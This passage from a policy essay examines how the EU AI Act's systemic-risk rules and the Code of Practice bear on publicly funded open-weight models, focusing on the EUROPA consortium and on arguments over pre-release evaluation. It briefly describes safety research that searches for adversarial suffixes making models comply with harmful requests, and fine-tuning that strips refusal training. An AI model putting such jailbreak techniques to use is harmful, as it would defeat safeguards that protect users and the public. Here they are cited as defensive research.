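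If such a consortium found the risks unacceptable, it would have to break either its commitment under the Code or its promise to the funder. The Code on its own would be a fairly weak excuse for missing the delivery date, because signing it was voluntary. Article 55 would be a much stronger excuse, because the grant requires recipients to obey EU law.

### How the Code treats downloadable weights

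The Code addresses downloadable weights most explicitly in its security rules. According to Commitment 6, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. For other models, the measures apply until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

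A publicly funded model would probably qualify for this exemption unless it was the best open-weight model in the world. Its consortium could then avoid most of the expense of protecting a shared supercomputer against determined thieves. But the exemption covers only security, so the consortium would still have to evaluate the model and decide whether the risks of releasing it were acceptable.

The rules on safeguards are less favourable to open release. Samwald and colleagues call for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and for providers to consider their release strategy when choosing them. Refusal training that works well behind an API may therefore be inadequate for a model that anyone can retrain. The chapter's examples of safeguards include keeping the weights private at first and widening access gradually, but the Code does not require this.

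The chapter also requires independent external evaluators in most cases. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception could help a public project whose model closely resembles an established one, but the project would need detailed information about the other model to prove the similarity.

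### Licences that count as open source

The Act uses its definition of a free and open-source licence to determine which providers get the exemptions. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, so their providers gain nothing under the Act by choosing a more permissive licence. The definition is still relevant for models below the threshold, and a funder could use it in a call that asks for an "open" model.

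A model can qualify for the exemptions only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, as Apache 2.0 does. A winner of the Large AI Grand Challenge that released its model for non-commercial use only would therefore not have qualified. The Commission also rules out licences that require separate permission once a product has a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do.

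The model must be free of charge in a broad sense. A provider would not meet this requirement if it charged companies but not academics, or if it offered the model only on its own website and showed advertisements there. The provider may charge for optional support. It must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, but need not publish the training data.

For safety reasons, the Commission allows a provider to verify users before they download the model, provided that it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The provider may use any personal data it collects for this purpose only to keep the model secure. A model with a gated download can therefore count as open source under the Act. A model released under the licence described in the Commission's 2024 call probably could not, because that licence was limited to European actors who met certain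 conditions.

The verification may not achieve much, because the licence must also allow redistribution. Anyone who passes the check can legally post the weights somewhere that has no check. The provider would have little more than a record of who downloaded the model from its own page.

The licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on using the model to develop biological weapons would surely be allowed. A ban on all military or police use is more doubtful, because it would target whole categories of users. Many open-source developers reject any restriction on use, and a funder that requires Apache 2.0 rules out even the narrow restrictions the Commission would accept.

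### Research models and public repositories

The AI Act may not apply to a university consortium while it is only doing research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes another exclusion, for research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market. A consortium can therefore train a large model, study it and share it among its partners without necessarily becoming a provider. These exclusions may no longer apply once it uploads the weights to a public repository.

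Under the Act, a developer supplies a model to the market when it provides the model as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's guidelines list the first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and treat the developer, not the repository, as the provider. But under the guidelines, each case still needs its own assessment. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says only that an open-source release "can" count as placing a model on the market.

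It is uncertain whether a public consortium's upload is a commercial activity. The consortium could point out that it sells nothing and that its members are mostly universities. The Commission could reply that some of the partners are companies and that the model is meant for companies to build on, which was the main purpose of the call that funded OpenEuroLLM. Under the EU's general handbook on product rules, which the guidelines cite, non-profit bodies can carry out commercial activities, and the supplier's intentions are among the factors to consider. I think the Commission has the better argument where a grant's stated aim is commercial uptake.

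The exclusion for pure research is an even weaker defence for a model under Apache 2.0, because the licence permits use for any purpose. A research-only licence would strengthen the defence, but it would disqualify the model from the open-source exemptions and would probably break the terms of a funding call that requires an open model.

The Commission seems not to want to regulate small academic models. It raised its draft threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP partly because the models below that level in its examples came from non-commercial researchers, whom it considered unrepresentative of the Act's targets. Because it raised the compute threshold instead of exempting universities, the change does not help a project a hundred times larger.

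Keeping the weights private does not necessarily exempt a provider from the Act's obligations either. A provider that builds a model into its own product or service is normally placing the model on the market. The exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to serving others and do not affect people's rights does not cover systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

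If the Act applies, the Commission expects the duties to fall usually on the consortium's coordinator, though they could fall on the consortium itself. Partners would do well to agree on who is responsible before training starts, because the two-week notification period may begin then.

### Enforcement and the limits of recall

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order providers to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. It could also fine a project it had funded. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a university consortium the relevant figure is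 €15 million, which is three-fifths of the budget of the call behind OpenEuroLLM.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Its capacity is limited, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The European Commission is still asking experts how to run "embedded evaluations" of these models, according to its *Call for participants*.

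A recall works fairly well for a closed model because the company can switch off the API. Recalling an open-weight model does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded, many of them outside the EU. Most of the people who hold those copies are not providers, so the Commission's powers over model providers do not apply to them.

EU lawmakers recognised this problem in a different context. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds a prohibition concerning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. A recital on that prohibition calls for corrective measures after misuse only where they are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. The recital doesn't apply to Article 55, but a provider could cite it as a guide to what lawmakers consider fair.

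The Commission therefore has to act before publication if it wants to keep a dangerous open model out of circulation. The notice of a planned training run gives it time, often months, and its officials encourage informal contact with providers during training. But the Act does not require a provider to obtain approval before release, so it does not make the consortium wait for the AI Office to finish its work before uploading the model.

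## EUROPA: a promised open model that may cross the threshold

EUROPA is the first publicly funded European project that may have to satisfy both an open-release requirement and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Its consortium has promised an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. The model could be well below the Act's threshold for systemic risk or several times above it, depending on how the consortium builds and trains it.

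### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission and EuroHPC opened the single-winner Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 and gave applicants two months to enter. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the Commission asked for a model "designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks" and offered the winner up to 2.5% of the whole EuroHPC network's computing capacity for one year. EuroHPC has procured 12 supercomputers so far, including its first exascale machines, JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

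A company had to lead each bid, though universities could join. Cineca, the Italian computing centre that runs Leonardo, lists the other conditions in its notice *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). The companies had to be established in the EU, be under EU control, have a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, and have expertise in all the official EU languages.

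Cineca's notice is also more explicit about release than the Commission's announcement, which refers only to "open models" that are expected to be widely available in Europe. Under compliance, Cineca lists full alignment with the AI Act and with open-science principles, "including open weights and architecture". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a summary for small technology companies, adds a commitment to "broad community access to resulting models".

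This is much firmer than the Commission's previous contest of this kind, the Large AI Grand Challenge. That one asked for only 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, and let winners publish a paper instead of a model. But the three public notices for the new contest don't name a licence or mention training data or code. They also don't name a safety test, set a pass mark or say what happens if the model turns out to be dangerous. The separate Guide for Applicants may be more specific, but the notices tell entrants only that they must open the weights and obey the Act, not which comes first if they cannot do both.

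### The winner and its promises

On 19 June, about a month later than planned, the Commission announced that EUROPA had won. The Milan company Domyn leads the consortium, which also includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. Domyn sells AI to banks, government bodies and other heavily regulated customers. Its earlier models include one with 263 billion parameters and one with 355 billion, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*, so it has worked at nearly the required scale before.

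The European Commission promised that the model would be "openly available" and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities" (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn (2026) described it as a frontier open-source model in all 24 official EU languages.

Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, went further six days later. In *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, Marchandon reported for Reuters that Sharka said the model would be fully open-source and reproducible, and that companies and governments could run it on their own machines for free. Domyn would train it from scratch and release it within a year.

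Domyn's promise of a "reproducible" model goes further than the contest required, since Domyn would also have to publish its training data and code. In the same interview, Sharka said that Domyn would gather data from institutional partners and expected the first agreements with governments within weeks. Government records could be very useful for training, especially in languages with little text online, but a ministry that shares them with Domyn may not want them published. Unless the agreements allow publication, Domyn will have to leave those data out or give up on full reproducibility.

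If the consortium uses its EuroHPC allocation for the full year, it could still be training the model in June 2027, the promised release date. It would then have no time to test the finished model before publishing it.

Domyn has since raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, according to an August report, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026). The money is for Colosseum, Domyn's own supercomputer in southern Italy, which the company has not publicly tied to EUROPA. On 20 October, Domyn released Domyn Edge, a model with only 4 billion parameters. The most recent description of EUROPA is in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports. It gives a planned size of about 500 billion parameters and a 2027 release under an open-source licence.

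### Which side of 10^25?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether EUROPA will cross the Act's threshold. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The computer has to store all the weights but, unlike with a dense model, uses only a fraction of them at a time. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, this estimate counts only the weights used for each token, which developers call active.

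The consortium has not published its design, so the following figures are illustrations:

| Design | Active weights | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 8 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | Nearly twice |
| Dense, 500 billion parameters | 500 billion | 13 trillion | 3.9 × 10^25 | Nearly four times |
| Mixture of experts | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | About a third |
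| Mixture of experts | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold |
| Mixture of experts | 130 billion | 13 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold |

A dense model of the minimum size, 400 billion parameters, would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens, less than half of what OpenEuroLLM used for the much smaller Prelude. There seems to be little reason to train such a large model on so few tokens, so EUROPA will almost certainly cross the threshold if it is dense.

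EUROPA probably won't be dense. Both the Commission and Cineca asked for modular designs and gave mixture-of-experts as their example. The table's figure of 13 trillion tokens is what Domyn used for Domyn Edge, according to 葉, so it is a reasonable guess at what the company has available. With that much data, a 500-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold only if more than about 128 billion of its parameters, roughly a quarter, were active.

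Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a very sparse model, with only 49 billion of its trillion parameters active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It would need about 34 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip did 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is an assumption and not a published figure, the run would come to about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. So even a very sparse model can approach the threshold if its developer has enough chips and data.

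EUROPA may have enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Under the assumptions used earlier for Leonardo (300 trillion operations a second per chip, half of that achieved in practice), such a run would occupy about 2,100 chips for a year. A 2.5% share would cover that if the whole EuroHPC network had the capacity of about 85,000 such chips. That seems plausible now that the network includes exascale machines with newer, faster chips. However, experiments and failed runs will use up part of the allocation.

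Domyn could also add its own computing power. Stanciuc reports that Colosseum has close to 6,000 Grace Blackwell chips and is rated at 115 exaflops, or 1.15 × 10^20 operations a second. Ratings like this usually assume very low-precision arithmetic, so real training would be far slower. At a twentieth of the rated speed, Colosseum would still reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. Any later training of the model on Colosseum would add to the EuroHPC total.

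The Commission's 400 billion figure is probably a plain parameter count. Cineca describes it as a minimum of 400 billion parameters, and the Commission's June announcement also treats it as a parameter count. But the Commission asked for a "computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters", which could mean that the model must do as much computation per token as a dense model of that size. In that case, a mixture-of-experts model would save no computation and would probably cross the threshold.

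The size requirement therefore doesn't determine whether the model will be classed as having systemic risk. The preference for modular designs makes it somewhat more likely that the model will stay below the threshold, but a consortium with spare computing time and a mandate to beat the best models in the world has an obvious reason to keep training.

### Beating the state of the art without matching it

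The contest's aim makes the systemic-risk rules harder to avoid. If EUROPA outperformed the state of the art across the board, it would be among the most advanced models, and the Commission could designate it however little compute it had used. If its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the consortium could avoid the duties only by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, even though the project had won a frontier AI contest.

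The two positions can be reconciled. The Commission asked for a model that does best on "a range of relevant tasks", and its announcement mentions manufacturing, healthcare and autonomous systems. EUROPA could be the world's best model at summarising Estonian medical records and still be years behind at chemistry or hacking. That is probably the most honest case the consortium could make, but it would still have to account for the Commission's statement that the model is meant to perform at the forefront of global AI, and for a remark by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that Europe can "match the best".

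Test scores should count for more than press releases, and competitors' scores would help the consortium argue that EUROPA is not among the most advanced models. In October, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given Large 4 a score of 38 on its general index, behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Large 4 was still the best model from outside the United States and China in those tests. Domyn is further behind. It compared its larger model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and according to Stanciuc nobody has independently reproduced the results. If EUROPA comes out in 2027 at about Mistral's current level, the consortium should find its argument fairly easy to make.

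However, a model can trail on a general index and still be much closer to the best models in one of the few areas that matter most for systemic risk. Large 4 got its best result on a cybersecurity test, according to Downing. The consortium would need results in those areas too, and the Commission, which also picked the project, would have to judge them.

### What happens to the promise

If EUROPA stays below the threshold and the Commission doesn't designate it, the consortium can publish everything it has promised. Whether the model also gets the open-source exemptions will depend on its licence, and some developers write their own terms, as Mistral planned to do for Large 4. The contest's demand for "full alignment" with the Act would add little, because the Act would not require any tests for dangerous capabilities in this case. The consortium could release a 500-billion-parameter model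 without anyone having checked whether it helps with biological weapons, unless it chose to check or its agreement with the funder required it to.

The Commission could still designate the model later, for instance after seeing unexpectedly high scores. If it did so after publication, thousands of people might already have copies by the time the duties to assess and reduce risk began.

A model above the threshold could reach the same position if the consortium contested the classification and won, and it could then release the model in full. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case, so the consortium could not simply upload the weights and wait for an answer. It could submit forecast scores before the main training run to leave more time for a decision, but the Commission would then have to accept in advance that its flagship project would fall short. Actual scores would be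 better evidence, but they would arrive close to the promised release date.

If instead the classification stands and the tests find an acceptable level of risk, open release is still lawful, but the consortium has to complete the evaluation and risk assessment first. Those would have to cover more than the finished assistant, because a reproducible release also includes the base model and probably checkpoints from before any safety training, and the Commission treats all of them as one model. It would not be enough for the assistant to refuse dangerous requests if the base model released with it answered them.

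The consortium might respond by publishing the final weights and the architecture, which are all that Cineca's notice specifically requires, and withholding early checkpoints or part of the data. That would keep the promise to the funder but break Sharka's promise of reproducibility.

The delay need not be long. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights of Large 4. An evaluation under the Act may well take longer, particularly for a consortium doing it for the first time. A delay of a few months would still allow a release in 2027, but the consortium would probably miss Sharka's original date.

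The promise of open release fails only if the risk is unacceptable and the consortium cannot reduce it enough while still publishing the weights. The contest's two conditions, open release and compliance with the Act, would then conflict. The Act should take precedence, and the consortium would have a strong defence for withholding the weights because the contest required compliance. This outcome is probably the least likely if EUROPA performs like Large 4, but the contest notices also give the least guidance on it. They don't specify whether the winner could keep its computing time or whether a safer model released later would count as delivery.

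The obvious fallback is to run the model on the consortium's own servers and offer it through an API. Giving public authorities, researchers and businesses access this way might satisfy the Commission's wish for a widely available model, but it would not meet the requirement for open weights. Domyn usually sells to banks and governments that want to run models themselves, and they could not do that with this one.

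Keeping the weights private would also be expensive. Sharka defended Europe's chances in June by arguing that training a frontier model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of users. EUROPA would have far fewer users than that, but its award covers one year of supercomputer time for training. Users of an open-weight model pay for the machines that run it, whereas the consortium would have to pay for them itself for as long as it kept a private model in service.

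## The case for releasing publicly funded models in full

Many European developers, researchers and campaigners want publicly funded AI projects to publish all their weights, training data and code. Some of them run such projects. When OpenEuroLLM started, its partners promised open models that would "democratize access to high-quality AI technologies" and strengthen European companies, according to its coordinator, Charles University. In November 2025, more than 40 organisations signed Mozilla's open letter *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), which asks European leaders for money and computing time for open-source AI. The signatories include Mistral, Hugging Face, the think tank Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that publishes training datasets. They have several reasons for wanting open models, some of which justify much less than full release.

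### Public money

The Free Software Foundation Europe has campaigned since 2017 under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!" It believes that people who pay for software through their taxes should be free to use, study, share and improve it. Taxpayers are also paying for EUROPA's year of supercomputer time, so by the same logic a small company in Porto should not have to buy the resulting model from Domyn.

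The Commission accepts the principle up to a point. Its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) uses the principle to guide the Commission's own choice of software, but allows closed products where "security, confidentiality or legal constraints require it". For AI, the strategy calls for open models "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", which is a vague condition. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) criticises the strategy for not being binding and calls for a mandatory rule in public tendering. The Commission will at least track the share of funded projects that commit to or deliver open-source or open-model outputs, which is an indicator in its *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026).

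In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Mozilla co-founder Baker (2026) proposes a firmer rule, that every AI model project seeking public funding should at least meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Projects that publish more would get more money and computing time. The definition requires a detailed description of the training data but not the data themselves, so OpenEuroLLM has already exceeded this minimum with Prelude. SPRIND's teams, which can apparently keep their work secret, would have to change their plans.

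Paying for research has never entitled the public to every result, which is a problem for the taxpayer argument. Horizon Europe lets recipients sell what they develop, and the call behind OpenEuroLLM covered only half of most recipients' costs. FSFE's slogan fits software that public bodies buy for themselves better than it fits a grant meant to help a company grow. Open weights also go to everybody, including American competitors who paid nothing. Public funding is therefore a decent reason to make openness the default, but a good enough opposing reason can override it, as the Commission's strategy already allows.

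Baker has a better argument, which is that open release protects a publicly funded asset when its owner changes. The company behind MySQL, a widely used open-source database, sold itself to a larger firm, which Oracle then bought. The founders disliked where Oracle was taking the project, so they continued it as MariaDB, which they could do only because the code was open. Domyn has borrowed heavily this year, and nobody knows who will own it in ten years. If it publishes EUROPA under an irrevocable licence, a future owner cannot take the model away from its users.

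### Inspecting and repeating the work

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI set out the scientific case in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which Hugging Face, LAION, Open Future, GitHub and Creative Commons also signed. The six organisations pointed out that source code is usually enough to explain and reproduce what an ordinary program does, but that to understand a trained model, researchers also need to know how it was trained and on what data.

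EleutherAI's Pythia models show what full access makes possible. All 16 were trained on the same data in the same order, and each has 154 intermediate checkpoints. If a Pythia model reproduces a paragraph from its training data, a researcher can find out when the model was trained on that paragraph, compare the checkpoints before and after, and look for the same effect in a larger version. An outsider with access only to a company's API can see the reproduced paragraph but can't do any of this analysis.

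OpenEuroLLM has produced similar research tools. In March 2026, it reported that it had helped to release 2-billion-parameter reference models in various languages, each trained on 100 billion tokens, so that others could compare languages and test methods on equal terms. Its grant also part-funded *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a set of baseline models for comparing training datasets. With LAION and others, the project built MixtureVitae, which it describes as the first permissively licensed dataset to match or beat strong datasets with less permissive terms. This somewhat weakens a common excuse for keeping training data closed. In Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap*, however, the project's coordinator, Jan Hajič, concedes that "there are some limitations" on the goal of opening everything.

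These examples are good evidence for openness but poor evidence about systemic-risk models, because they are so small. Training one of the reference models took roughly this much compute:

6 × (2 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about one eight-thousandth of the AI Act's upper threshold, so a release condition that applied only above the threshold would not affect this work. Few laboratories could repeat a run of 10^25 FLOP, so for a model like EUROPA, "reproducible" would mostly mean that outsiders could inspect the recipe. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* suggests that Europe can lead with multilingual and sector-specific models and need not compete only on size.

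Open Future's *European Public AI Policy Brief* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) argues that Europe needs a family of permanently open public models intended to stay at or near the frontier, alongside smaller specialised ones. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI as a democratic countermodel to private dominance*, which presents an earlier white paper, says at least one fully open model should be comparable with the best proprietary systems. It argues that without one, public engagement with the most advanced AI will remain limited.

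A finding about a model with 2 billion parameters may not hold for one with 500 billion, and independent researchers cannot check unless they have a large model to study. They could do most of this checking just as well if the model were released a few months later, so the scientific argument against waiting for a safety test is rather weak, though it is strong against keeping a model closed permanently.

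### Safety research

EleutherAI and its co-signatories also argued in the 2023 paper that openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can trace harmful behaviour to its cause. Their example was Lensa, an app that turns selfies into glamorous portraits and that produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of images and captions. A journalist searched the dataset and found specific pictures that encouraged the behaviour. The signatories acknowledged that the dataset's openness had not prevented the bias, but noted that closed systems had similar biases whose origins outsiders could not investigate.

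Openness can be uncomfortable for developers in such cases because it gives their critics the evidence. Baker observes that publishing training data has led to complaints and lawsuits over copyright and privacy, which a developer can avoid by keeping the data secret. She thinks policy should favour documented datasets that people can correct, because developers benefit from hiding the harm when they can keep data secret.

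Other safety research requires control over training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes experiments on when in pre-training to add material that teaches a model to behave safely. The researchers tested their models after pre-training, after instruction tuning, and after further training on harmless maths problems, which can unintentionally weaken safe behaviour. They also searched for adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it. The search method calculates how each change to the suffix affects the model's answer, which requires access to the weights. The researchers also examined how the models represented safe and unsafe requests internally.

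Researchers could not run this study through an ordinary API, because they have to vary the pre-training themselves. They need data, code and a lot of computing time, but not the published weights of a frontier model. The finished weights of the largest model, which worry regulators most, matter more for checking whether such results hold at scale.

Baker makes a broader security argument from her time at Mozilla. In the early days of its browser, people often asked whether open development made it less secure. Mozilla let anyone inspect its code, paid people who reported bugs, and fixed the bugs quickly. Baker says Firefox raised the standard for all browsers, while some of the biggest closed-software companies put convenience and profit before their customers' safety. She sees the same mistaken distrust of open code in this year's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good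 at finding software vulnerabilities. Britain's National Health Service responded by making its code repositories private by default. Days later, the UK's Government Digital Service published guidance that code should stay open by default.

The comparison with browsers no longer holds after release, because Mozilla could update its users' copies of Firefox but a developer cannot update downloaded weights. Openness therefore helps defenders less with weights than with code, though what they learn from one open model can still make later models safer, including closed ones.

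### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The argument from sovereignty became much stronger on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national-security grounds (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality on shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off for everyone. The White House told Britain that there was "zero chance" of an exemption (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*). The US government lifted the controls within weeks, and Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available throughout, but Europeans had seen that another government could cut off their access without notice. The Commission announced EUROPA's victory a week after the order.

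Austria's government has already protected some of its own work against this kind of cut-off. Its GovGPT platform, which helps officials search documents and handle parliamentary requests, runs Mistral models in the federal data centre, according to 0dev's *Austria Rolls Out GovGPT AI Platform Using Mistral and Open WebUI*. The stated reasons are data privacy and compliance, but having the weights on Austrian machines also means that a foreign government can't cut off access simply by ordering a supplier to switch off an API.

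But a public body can get this protection without anyone publishing the weights. The Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) similarly justifies choosing Mistral on the grounds that on-site systems keep critical information secure and confidential. Those benefits come from running the model locally, which a private licence can also allow. Domyn already sells its models to banks and governments on that basis. If sovereignty only means that European institutions can keep using a model, the consortium could give them copies and keep the weights off the public internet.

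Supporters of open release reasonably reply that contracts expire, suppliers change hands, and a school or a ten-person company cannot negotiate the terms that a ministry can. Mozilla and its co-signatories argue that "closed systems create dependency, open systems create capacity". Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that European businesses need a model they can build on, not just one they can license. Open weights make this possible for organisations too small to interest a supplier.

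China is a more awkward case for them. Over the past year, Chinese models accounted for 41% of model downloads on Hugging Face, and in mid-July the six most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were all open models from Chinese companies. Europeans can run these on their own servers, and the Chinese government cannot take back the copies. Baker replies that a user who downloads a finished model does not learn how its developers made their decisions and may struggle to maintain or replace it. She recommends an exit plan for any such model. Her argument is a strong reason to train models in Europe but a weaker one to publish their weights, since the engineers who train EUROPA will gain much of that knowledge either way. Publishing the data and code, however, would spread it to people outside the consortium.

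Open weights also solve only part of the dependency problem. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that a model needs computing power, further training and oversight before it is useful, and that few organisations can provide them. A European ministry could own a copy of EUROPA and still run it on American chips. The Commission puts the EU's share of global semiconductor production at only about 10%. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) warns that open European models could also come to depend on training data outside European control.

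### Rules that bind only public projects

Some supporters of open release also object that a condition on publicly funded models would put European developers at a disadvantage. While a European consortium waited for permission to publish, American companies could go on selling closed models and Chinese companies could go on releasing open ones. LAION's *Open letter to EU Parliament* warned that broad new requirements in the draft AI Act could stifle open-source research. The joint paper of 2023 argued more specifically that volunteer projects could not easily pay independent auditors and often did not control the computers on which they trained their models.

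The complaint is weaker for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because the AI Act's duty to evaluate them also binds private and foreign providers on the EU market. A grant condition that repeated this duty would put EUROPA at no new disadvantage in Europe. Below the threshold, private developers usually have no such duty, so a funder that required the same tests would burden only its own projects. The funder could reply that those projects receive public money or free computing time in return.

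The same rules can still be harder for open developers to meet. If they find a problem late, they have to solve it before they upload the weights, while a company with a closed model can add a filter and launch on time. A funder could remove this disadvantage only by accepting more risk.

Most of these organisations do not reject regulation. The 2023 signatories accepted basic duties for all large models and heavier ones for models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold, which the AI Office would review. The final Act has a similar structure. Osborne (2025), in the Linux Foundation Europe guide *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, tells developers that the open-source exemptions "are not blank cheques". The AI researcher Yann LeCun took a harder line in a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, arguing that fears about AI are overblown, according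 to Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. If he is right, a release condition would have little harm to prevent, but his claim is about risk, not the benefits of openness.

Companies with a commercial interest in open models also take part in this debate. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open-weight models in the United States, had 235 company signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. That is true, and the argument also benefits Nvidia, a signatory that sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. In Europe, Mistral, which makes open-weight models, signed the Mozilla letter asking for public money for open-source AI.

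The advocates have said less about what a project should do when a test goes badly. Baker's 13 recommendations include a publicly funded programme to help open-source projects find and fix software vulnerabilities before release. None of the recommendations covers a model that still poses an unacceptable risk after its developers have finished fixing it.

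## The case for requiring an evaluation before release

Many people who want publicly funded AI to be open by default would make an exception for the most capable models. They think a project should publish the weights of a systemic-risk model only after tests show that the added risk is acceptable. The project could still publish its papers, its code and any smaller models straight away. If the systemic-risk model failed the tests, the project would keep the weights private while it tried to fix the problem.

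The AI Act already requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk. If the grant also made release conditional on an evaluation, the project would know before training what evaluation result it needed. It could also withhold a dangerous model and still keep its promise to the funder.

### Who supports it

The idea predates the current generation of models. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 21 co-authors wrote *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought openness had done much more good than harm up to then, and did not claim that any existing model was too risky to publish. But they expected some future models to give real help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and argued that developers should not open those models, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved.

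Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, state the rule more firmly in *Beyond the Binary*. They want developers to open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. They complain that whether a model is opened currently depends on who trained it. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and warned that it might give dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek let anyone download R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is a bit loose because general benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, as Özcan and colleagues partly acknowledge.

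Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics accused it in July 2026 of wanting to ban open ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a company statement and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He also welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

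Amodei rejected an industry letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). As a counterexample, he argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a vaccination campaign takes years even when it goes well. He wants tests to settle such questions, but in his statement he doesn't specify what score a model would need or what should happen to one that fails.

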